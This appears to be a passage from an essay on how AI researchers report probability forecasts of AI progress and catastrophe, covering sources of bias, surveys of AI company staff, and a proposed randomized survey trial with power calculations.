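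An instruction to be realistic could plausibly correct this mistake. An official who gave the reliability NASA required might have given a different number if asked for the reliability they expected, but an official protecting the budget probably would not have.

In *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman also describes asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would prevent a flight from being completed. Two engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, and the third's was 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that he could not quantify it, then gave 1 in 100,000 when pressed. The engineers gave much higher figures than their manager even though he was in the room. Writing the answers down separately may have helped, because nobody could hear the manager's number first.

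None of this evidence is experimental, since nobody assigned people at random to be engineers or managers, and the two groups differed in knowledge as well as incentives. It does suggest that people close to the technical work can give much better estimates than those responsible for the programme. The engineers were hardly independent of the project, so a survey that excluded everyone with an interest in a project could lose the people who know the most about it.

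### Honest optimism and strategic misrepresentation

Feynman's two explanations appear again in research on large construction projects. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared forecast and actual costs for 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Planners had underestimated the cost of almost nine in ten, and actual costs were on average 28% higher than forecast. The estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, meaning planners gave figures they knew were too low to get their projects approved.

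They argued that honest mistakes would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, and that planners would learn from them. This argument rules out random error but not wishful thinking, which would also push most estimates in one direction and could easily last for 70 years. Football fans, for example, did not become less biased towards their own team over a season of feedback.

Selection could produce the same pattern without dishonesty or wishful thinking. Suppose two projects will each cost $100 million, and each honest estimate is equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million. If the government approves whichever looks cheaper, the approved estimate will be $80 million three times out of four, and $90 million on average. Approved projects will therefore cost an average of $10 million more than estimated, even though neither team's estimates were biased. Investors who fund the AI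 company with the most ambitious schedule could be disappointed for the same reason.

In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), Flyvbjerg gave honest optimism a larger role. He suggested that it explains more of the error than misrepresentation does when political and organisational pressure is low, and less when the pressure is high. Comparing a project with similar past ones helps a planner who wants an accurate forecast, but a planner who wants approval can ignore the comparison or choose convenient cases. Such a planner will probably keep underestimating unless low estimates are penalised or somebody else makes the forecast.

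Sincere optimism is usually hard to tell apart from deliberate misrepresentation because we see only the public forecast. Shefrin (2020), in *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*, discusses a case with some evidence of both. In early February 2020, President Trump's private remarks to the journalist Bob Woodward implied 125,000 to 150,000 American deaths from COVID-19 in a year. Later that month, Trump said in public that the 15 known cases would soon be close to zero. He told Woodward in March that he had wanted to play the danger down to avoid a panic. Deaths passed 200,000 in September, so Shefrin reads the private view as mildly optimistic and the public one as a deliberate misrepresentation.

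If researchers publicly give a lower risk estimate than they privately believe, a survey would need to make them willing to report the private figure. Telling them to be realistic doesn't do this, because they already know their public number is too low. The instruction addresses only the optimism in the private figure, which is a separate and smaller problem.

Shefrin's account also shows that forecasts from outside an organisation can be too low. In mid-April 2020, a forecasting institute at the University of Washington projected about 60,000 American deaths. On 4 May it more than doubled the figure to about 134,000, once it was clear that states were lifting restrictions. Much of the change came from a new assumption about policy, and an outside forecaster can get such assumptions wrong as easily as an insider can. The students who predicted when other people would finish a task were also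 no more accurate than the people doing it.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

In *The AI expectations gap*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the company's staff and the public what AI will be able to do. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 American adults, both polled in August 2026. The table adds some results from the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

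| Expectation or experience | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to do this by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Suitable tasks take a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those using AI at work) | 59% |

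These correlations could reflect what staff know, what they hope for or who gets hired. Using AI more seems to explain at most part of the gap. According to TecnoAndroid, the survey listed eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and 28% of Americans who had never used AI tools expected AI to manage at least seven of them by 2030. The share was 56% among regular users at work and 96% among Anthropic's staff. Even if using AI caused the whole difference between the first two groups, the 40-point gap between regular users and Anthropic's staff would remain.

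The gap also extends beyond one company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI experts expected generative AI to assist with 80% of American working hours by 2030, compared with the public's 10%. People who work in AI expect faster change than the public does, perhaps because of the work itself or because of who chooses it.

TecnoAndroid argues that privileged access to AI models can't fully explain the gap, because staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do now. That is reasonable, but access could still matter, because watching several generations of models improve may teach someone more about the speed of progress than about its current level. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report on the same survey, points out that staff often try models before release. They also have larger budgets for using AI.

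According to the report on IT之家, most Anthropic staff also expected American unemployment to exceed 12% by 2030, while most American workers expected about 8% or less. The staff therefore expected AI to do more, and to disrupt the job market more, than the workers did. An employer that sells AI might encourage the first expectation, but it has no obvious reason to encourage the second. This is some evidence against the idea that a commercial interest makes staff optimistic about everything.

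Anthropic's staff also have unusual control over the outcome. When they predict how much of their own work AI will do, they are partly predicting what they will build and how they will use it, so their forecast could be right about Anthropic but too high for everyone else.

An instruction to be realistic might lower these forecasts without necessarily making them more accurate. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the people who expected less from AI did worse on the questions about its progress. Anthropic's published key findings concern capabilities, work and unemployment, so they don't show whether its staff overestimate or underestimate the risk of catastrophe.

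### Companies and universities

Interviews help explain how such differences arise. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven working at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. They mainly discussed whether AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own development. Twenty of the researchers named this possibility as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

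The researchers described how workplaces can affect forecasts through belief, hiring and reporting. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen how fast AI improved and how earlier arguments for a slowdown proved false. Company researchers said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the companies. More sceptical participants said that companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do because they depend on investors.

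The pressure to keep quiet about risk seemed stronger in universities than in companies. A company researcher said leaders raised these worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. A PhD student said academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise an idea seem not to know enough about it. Another company researcher, speaking as an outsider, thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding.

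Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they recruited through personal networks and recommendations. They did not choose participants at random, and people who wanted to discuss an intelligence explosion were presumably more likely to accept. The interviews are good evidence that these pressures exist in some places, but not of how common the pressures are or how much they change anyone's estimate.

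If the accounts are right, an instruction to be realistic could have opposite effects in different workplaces. Some respondents may take "realistic" to mean what sensible colleagues would say. They might lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe if they work in a sceptical university department, and raise it if they work at a company whose leaders talk openly about the danger. An average across both groups could then show no effect.

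### Private fears and public estimates

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes his allegation that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

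That would be a reporting shift, but the evidence is one person's account of conversations that nobody else can check. The account also concerns how executives phrase things, not whether they give false probabilities. An executive could say "serious risk" in public and "I'm terrified" in private while believing the probability is 15% both times.

Some people at these companies openly state high estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that AI could kill everyone, and put the probability above 10% within the next decade. The ESPAI's median for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment is less than half that, over a period ten times as long. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill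 Humans* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%.

So it is not a general rule that employees understate the risk to protect their employer, although many of them could. People who speak out are not a random sample, and those with the most to lose may stay silent. The estimates that employees give publicly could also be too low, since someone who says "above 10%" is reporting accurately whether they believe 11% or 60%.

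Marks also wrote that more senior employees at Anthropic tend to be more concerned. If that is right, seniority doesn't push estimates of danger in a fixed direction, because at NASA managers gave the lowest estimates. The difference may come from who rises to senior positions, since Anthropic's founders made safety central to the company, whereas NASA's managers had a launch programme to defend. It may also come from what each group could say without harming itself.

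It is also unclear whether financial incentives favour higher or lower risk estimates. A warning that AI could kill everyone might make a company's product seem more powerful, and Coxon anticipated suspicion of this motive by writing that the warning was not a marketing stunt. But the warning might also frighten investors and regulators. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that Hubinger's statement could complicate Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. If so, he gave his estimate despite his employer's financial interest.

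Coxon had a smaller financial stake than most. He told the news site Axios that staff had to stay six months before receiving their Anthropic shares, and that he had left after four (Mills, 2026, *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held shares in OpenAI, though, so he could gain or lose money from a warning that affected the whole industry.

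People whose job is to prevent a disaster have a reason besides money to think it likely, because a likely disaster makes their work more important. That could raise the risk estimates of safety researchers such as Hubinger and Marks, just as hope for a product might lower those of its developers. Safety researchers may also have chosen their work because they already thought the risk was high.

Speaking out had become easier by July 2026. By then, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of a real risk that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Employees who see their chief executive's name on such a statement have much less reason to fear adding their own. But some may then sign to fit in, and the list of signatories doesn't show who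 declined or why. The statement also gives no probabilities, so people who put the risk at 2% and at 50% could both sign it.

People outside the companies have supported the warnings too. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. According to IBTimes Australia, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. These statements make it less likely that the high estimates come only from the culture of one company. But they are not fully independent evidence, because the people involved know one another's work and were reacting to the same events.

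Hinton has also said that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". If an employer protected its staff from any consequences, they might report their guesses more honestly, but the guesses would be no better informed.

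## How to test a realism instruction on AI researchers

A survey team could test a realism instruction by randomly assigning researchers different instructions and keeping everything else the same. A trial about the size of the 2023 ESPAI could detect a moderate change in estimates of catastrophe. Showing that the new estimates are more accurate would be much harder, because a test of accuracy depends on the number of questions as well as the number of people.

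### The instructions

The team would divide respondents at random into four groups, or arms. Each person would see the same instruction above every forecasting question.

| Arm | Exact text |
|---|---|
| No instruction | (nothing) |
| Realism | "Please give realistic estimates." |
| True probability | "Please give your true probability, however high or low." |
| Procedural | "Before you answer, write one reason why the probability could be higher than your first guess and one reason why it could be lower. Then give your estimate." |

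The true-probability instruction is unlikely to be read in the other senses of "realistic". If the realism instruction changes the answers and this one doesn't, the word "realistic" probably caused the change. Under the procedural instruction, researchers give reasons on both sides, because giving reasons on only one side could shift everyone's estimates in the same direction, whether or not they needed correcting.

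Writing reasons takes time, and Sjåstad and Baumeister found that a short delay alone can make people less optimistic. The survey software should therefore make everyone wait 30 seconds before answering and record how long they take. This would reduce but not eliminate the difference in thinking time.

### The questions

The catastrophe question would repeat word for word the ESPAI's question about extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years, so that the team can compare the answers with those from 2023. It would come first so that no other forecast could influence it. The capability question would ask for the probability of HLMI within 20 years. It should leave out the ESPAI's clause about undisrupted science, since a realism instruction might lead people to ignore that clause.

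Ten more questions would resolve within a year, half about welcome outcomes and half about unwelcome ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a LEAP survey from May and June 2026, includes some questions that could be adapted. One is how much money Americans will report losing to cybercrime. The FBI's total for 2025 was nearly $21 billion, and the median expert expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. A survey in early 2027 could include the question of whether the 2026 total will exceed $28 billion.

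LEAP also asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. The team would need to decide which events count before anyone answers.

Asking about both welcome and unwelcome outcomes helps show how an instruction changes estimates, even before the questions resolve. If the instruction removes wishful thinking, estimates should rise for unwelcome outcomes and fall for welcome ones. If people take "realistic" to mean "moderate", low estimates should rise and high ones should fall, whether or not the outcome is welcome. If people respond by describing the future they expect, estimates should move towards 0% or 100%.

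At the end, everyone would answer one more question: "When you estimated the risk of catastrophe, what were you trying to give?" The options would appear in random order:

- the probability I believe
- what I expect to happen
- my estimate after correcting for my hopes
- an estimate that allows for setbacks
- a figure that sensible colleagues would accept
- something else

All four arms need this question because people interpret a forecasting question even when no instruction tells them how. The team should compare how often respondents in each arm choose each option. Comparing the forecasts of people who chose different options would be misleading, since people who defer to colleagues may have had lower estimates anyway. Few people will admit to deferring, so the team should also watch some researchers answer a draft of the survey. AI Impacts already tests its questions by having people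 talk aloud as they answer.

### Who sees the answers

Half of the participants in each arm would read, "Only the research team will see your individual answers." The other half would read, "We will send your answers, with your name, to the head of research at your workplace."

The second statement has to be true, so the team would need participants' permission first. It could invite people to a study in which a coin toss decides whether their employer sees their answers, and assign only those who agree. The two halves would then be similar, but people with the most to hide would probably decline, so the trial might understate how much an employer's seeing the answers changes them. After the last question, the team should offer people in the half assigned to share their answers the chance to keep them private. If nobody knows about the offer beforehand, it can't affect the answers.

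Company staff are especially important here, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that they were only 61% as common among people who answered the 2023 ESPAI as among those who didn't. The team should recruit more of them and randomise separately within companies and universities, because an instruction might raise estimates in one group and lower them in the other.

### How many people the trial needs

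The number of people depends on how much researchers disagree and how small a change the team wants to detect. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers in log-odds and *δ* is the difference between two arms, each arm needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*²/*δ*² ≈ 15.7 *σ*²/*δ*²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ*. A change in the forecast from 5% to 7.5% is a *δ* of 0.43. If *σ* is 2, detecting that change takes about 336 people per arm.

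Estimating *σ*, the spread of answers in log-odds, from the 2023 ESPAI is better than guessing it. If the answers are normally distributed in log-odds and the median is low, a larger *σ* puts the mean probability further above the median. The estimate is therefore the *σ* that reproduces both the published median and the published mean. The table uses the medians and means from AI Impacts.

| Question | Median | Mean | Implied *σ* | People per arm |
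|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% | 2.4 | 484 |
| Extinction through loss of control | 10% | 19.4% | 1.9 | 303 |
| Extinction within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 2.15 | 389 |

The last row is the one that matters for this trial. Its curve implies that about 42% of researchers had an estimate above 7.5%, which they would round to 10% or more. The actual share who answered 10% or more was 41%, so the curve fits reasonably well.

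For HLMI within 20 years, Adamczewski reports that the 15th percentile of the answers was 4% and the 85th was 75%. On a normal curve those points are 2.07 standard deviations apart, which makes *σ* about 2.06 in log-odds. Detecting a fall from 30% to 25% would take more than 1,000 people per arm. The answers date from October 2023, so a pilot should check whether researchers now disagree more or less.

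If the team compares each of the three instructions with no instruction at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can approach 14%. A simple remedy is to test each comparison at about 1.7%, a third of the original level, which requires a larger sample.

| Comparisons | People per arm |
|---|---|
| One instruction against none | 389 |
| Each of three instructions against none | 518 |
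| Every pair of arms | 600 |
| Whether one instruction works differently when the employer can see | 1,554 |

A trial with 600 people per arm would need 2,400 in total, compared with the ESPAI's 2,778 respondents in 2023. Paying each of them $50, as AI Impacts did, would cost $120,000. A sample of this size would be enough to compare the instructions, but it could detect only a large change in an instruction's effect from employer visibility. If too few researchers agreed to the visible condition, the team could drop it and still test the four instructions.

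Some effects are too small to detect with the number of researchers available. Detecting a shift of 0.1, about the size of the effect of wishes on likelihood ratings for unwanted cards, would take about 7,300 people per arm, or 29,000 in total. AI Impacts had only 18,459 working email addresses in 2023.

Adjusting for participants' earlier answers could reduce the number of people needed. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted people who had taken part in previous surveys and asked them the same questions again. If old and new answers correlated at 0.6, the adjustment would cut the required sample by 36%, from 518 to about 332 people per arm.

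### Why rounding hides a shift

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports that people commonly round to the nearest 5 percentage points. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) explains that an answer of 5% from someone who rounds this way could mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%.

Suppose an instruction raises everyone's private estimate by 0.43 in log-odds. Of two people who originally rounded their estimates to 5%, one at 3% moves to about 4.5% and still writes 5%, while one at 6% moves to about 9% and writes 10%. If the private estimates of people who write 5% are spread evenly in log-odds across the range that rounds to 5%, about 38% of these people will switch to 10%. So if 20% of respondents originally wrote 5% and 41% wrote 10% or more, the share writing 10% or more rises only to about 49%. The median answer stays at 5%, although every private estimate has risen.

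The share of researchers in the ESPAI who put the probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI at 50% or more rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, even though the median stayed at 5% (Grace, 2023, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*).

Averaging the log-odds avoids this problem but not every effect of rounding. *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* (2026) cites a study in which smokers tended to report round numbers, which could bias the estimate of their average cigarette consumption. An instruction might also change how people round. A researcher taking more care might write 3% instead of 5% without having changed their mind.

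Visibility could also affect rounding. *Video in Survey Interviews* found that more people rounded at least once in live video interviews than in a web survey, and it treats rounding as a sign of less thoughtful answers. *Touching beliefs* raises the possibility that people also answer 50% when they are unsure what to say. The team should therefore report how many people in each arm gave a multiple of 5, and how many gave exactly 50%.

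### Answers of 0% and 100%

Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so a single such answer makes the average log-odds impossible to calculate. These answers are common. In the 2022 ESPAI, 25% of respondents gave a 0% probability to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI.

Analysts can replace 0% with a small number, but the number they choose greatly affects the overall *σ* and how many people they need to detect a shift of 0.43. The table shows both for a case where a quarter of respondents answer 0% and the others' answers average 10% on the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of 1.4.

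| 0% replaced by | Overall *σ* | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.8 | 275 |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 473 |
| 0.01% | 3.3 | 899 |
| 0.0001% | 5.2 | 2,251 |

These figures assume that the average shifts by 0.43 in every case. If the people at 0% don't move, the others have to move further to produce that average shift. If an instruction persuades some people to write 5% instead of 0%, the measured effect will depend on the value substituted for 0% in the analysis.

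None of the replacements is obviously right. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament let participants give tiny probabilities, and some did. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the forecasts to annual risks, and its figures imply that about one in twenty of the non-zero forecasts for extinction by AI this century was below one in a million. The lowest was about one in 100 billion.

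The main test should therefore use ranks to estimate how often a random person from one arm gives a higher answer than a random person from another. The result doesn't depend on how far below 1% an answer of 0% is placed. If answers are normally distributed, this test needs only about 5% more people than comparing averages. The team could then report the difference in log-odds, replacing answers of 0% and 100% with values chosen in advance, such as 0.1% and 99.9%, and repeat the calculation with other values. It should also report the share of exact zeros in each arm, because an instruction might mainly stop people from ruling out catastrophe.

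### What the resolving questions can show

A difference between arms shows that an instruction changed the forecasts. To learn whether it made them more accurate, the team would compare Brier scores on the questions that resolve. With hundreds of people per arm, a difference in scores can look very precise, but everyone is forecasting the same ten events, so the instruction may just have happened to push people the right way on those questions.

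Suppose the correct probability of an event is 30%, people without an instruction say 40%, and an instruction brings them down to 30%. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.09. If it does, the score worsens from 0.36 to 0.49. The expected improvement is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

That effect is small compared with the chance variation in each outcome. The team would need about 660 independent questions of this kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting the correction of a 20-point bias would still take about 165.

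Ten questions could therefore reveal only very large gains or losses in accuracy. A better design would draw each person's ten questions at random from a pool of several hundred. Questions about whether cybercrime losses will exceed $25 billion, $28 billion and $31 billion would not be independent, since one surprise could decide all three. The team should also avoid a pool in which most events are unlikely, because any instruction that lowered estimates would then tend to appear to improve accuracy.

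This makes it hard to include short-term questions that resemble a catastrophe. In the LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would occur by 2031. Together these estimates imply a chance of roughly 3% a year, so a one-year version of the question would probably resolve "no" however good the forecasts were.

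A realism instruction's effect on short-term forecasts might not carry over to forecasts of catastrophe. People may restrain their wishful thinking when somebody will soon check the answer, so the instruction could leave short-term forecasts unchanged and still remove a bias about extinction. It could also improve short-term forecasts by prompting people to look up recent figures, which would help much less with an event that has never happened.

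### Drop-out and guessing the purpose

Random assignment keeps the arms comparable only if participants finish the survey. About 95% of those who started the 2023 ESPAI finished it, compared with 73% in 2022. Drop-out could easily differ between arms, because some instructions take more work to follow and some researchers will be nervous about their employer.

For example, suppose 40% of researchers would give a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and a quarter of that 40% drop out when they learn that their employer will see their answer. The share among those who remain falls to 30/90, or 33%, although nobody has changed their estimate.

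The team should assign people to arms just before the first forecast and report how many drop out of each. It can also check whether drop-out could explain a result. For example, 95% of the anonymous half might finish but only 85% of the visible half. The team can then remove the highest 10.5% of the anonymous answers and compare the halves again, then restore those answers and do the same with the lowest 10.5%. If a difference remains both times, drop-out alone is unlikely to explain it.

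Respondents may also guess what the trial is testing and give the answer they think the team wants. Guessing is harder because each person sees only one instruction, and the team can make it harder still by describing the topic in the invitation as broadly as the ESPAI does. Colleagues may compare surveys, so the team should keep the survey open for only a week or two. It can ask people at the end what they thought the study was about, but it shouldn't exclude those who guessed correctly. The purpose may be easier to guess in some arms than in others, so excluding these people could leave different kinds of people in each arm.

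### How to interpret the results

The team should write down in advance what it would conclude from the most likely patterns.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the realism instruction changes the answers | The word "realistic" changed what people thought the question asked for |
| The true-probability instruction raises estimates of catastrophe, but only when employers can see | People had been reporting less than they believed |
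| Unwelcome outcomes become more likely and welcome ones less likely | The instruction reduced wishful thinking |
| Low answers rise and high ones fall | People gave more moderate answers |
| Only the procedural instruction changes the answers | People needed something specific to consider |
| Visibility lowers estimates in every arm, and no instruction helps | Anonymity matters more than the wording |
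| Answers change but accuracy gets worse | The instruction did harm, at least on those questions |

Answers to the follow-up question could strengthen or weaken most of these explanations. If only the realism instruction lowered estimates, and people in that arm were more likely to say they gave what they expected to happen, the survey should not use the word "realistic". If the procedural instruction changed the answers, people's written reasons would help explain the change.

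The results may also show no difference. With 600 people per arm and a *σ* of 2.15, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.24 in log-odds on either side of the estimate. An estimated difference of zero would rule out an effect large enough to move a 5% estimate above about 6.3% or below about 4%. Smaller effects would remain possible, but they would matter little compared with the differences that other wording changes produce.

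Even if the average doesn't change, the instruction could have two effects that cancel out, such as less wishful thinking among some researchers and more deference to colleagues among others. The team should check whether the spread of answers, the share of zeros and the answers to the follow-up question differ between arms, and whether answers from researchers at companies and universities moved in opposite directions. If none of these changed either, there would be little reason to add the instruction to a survey.
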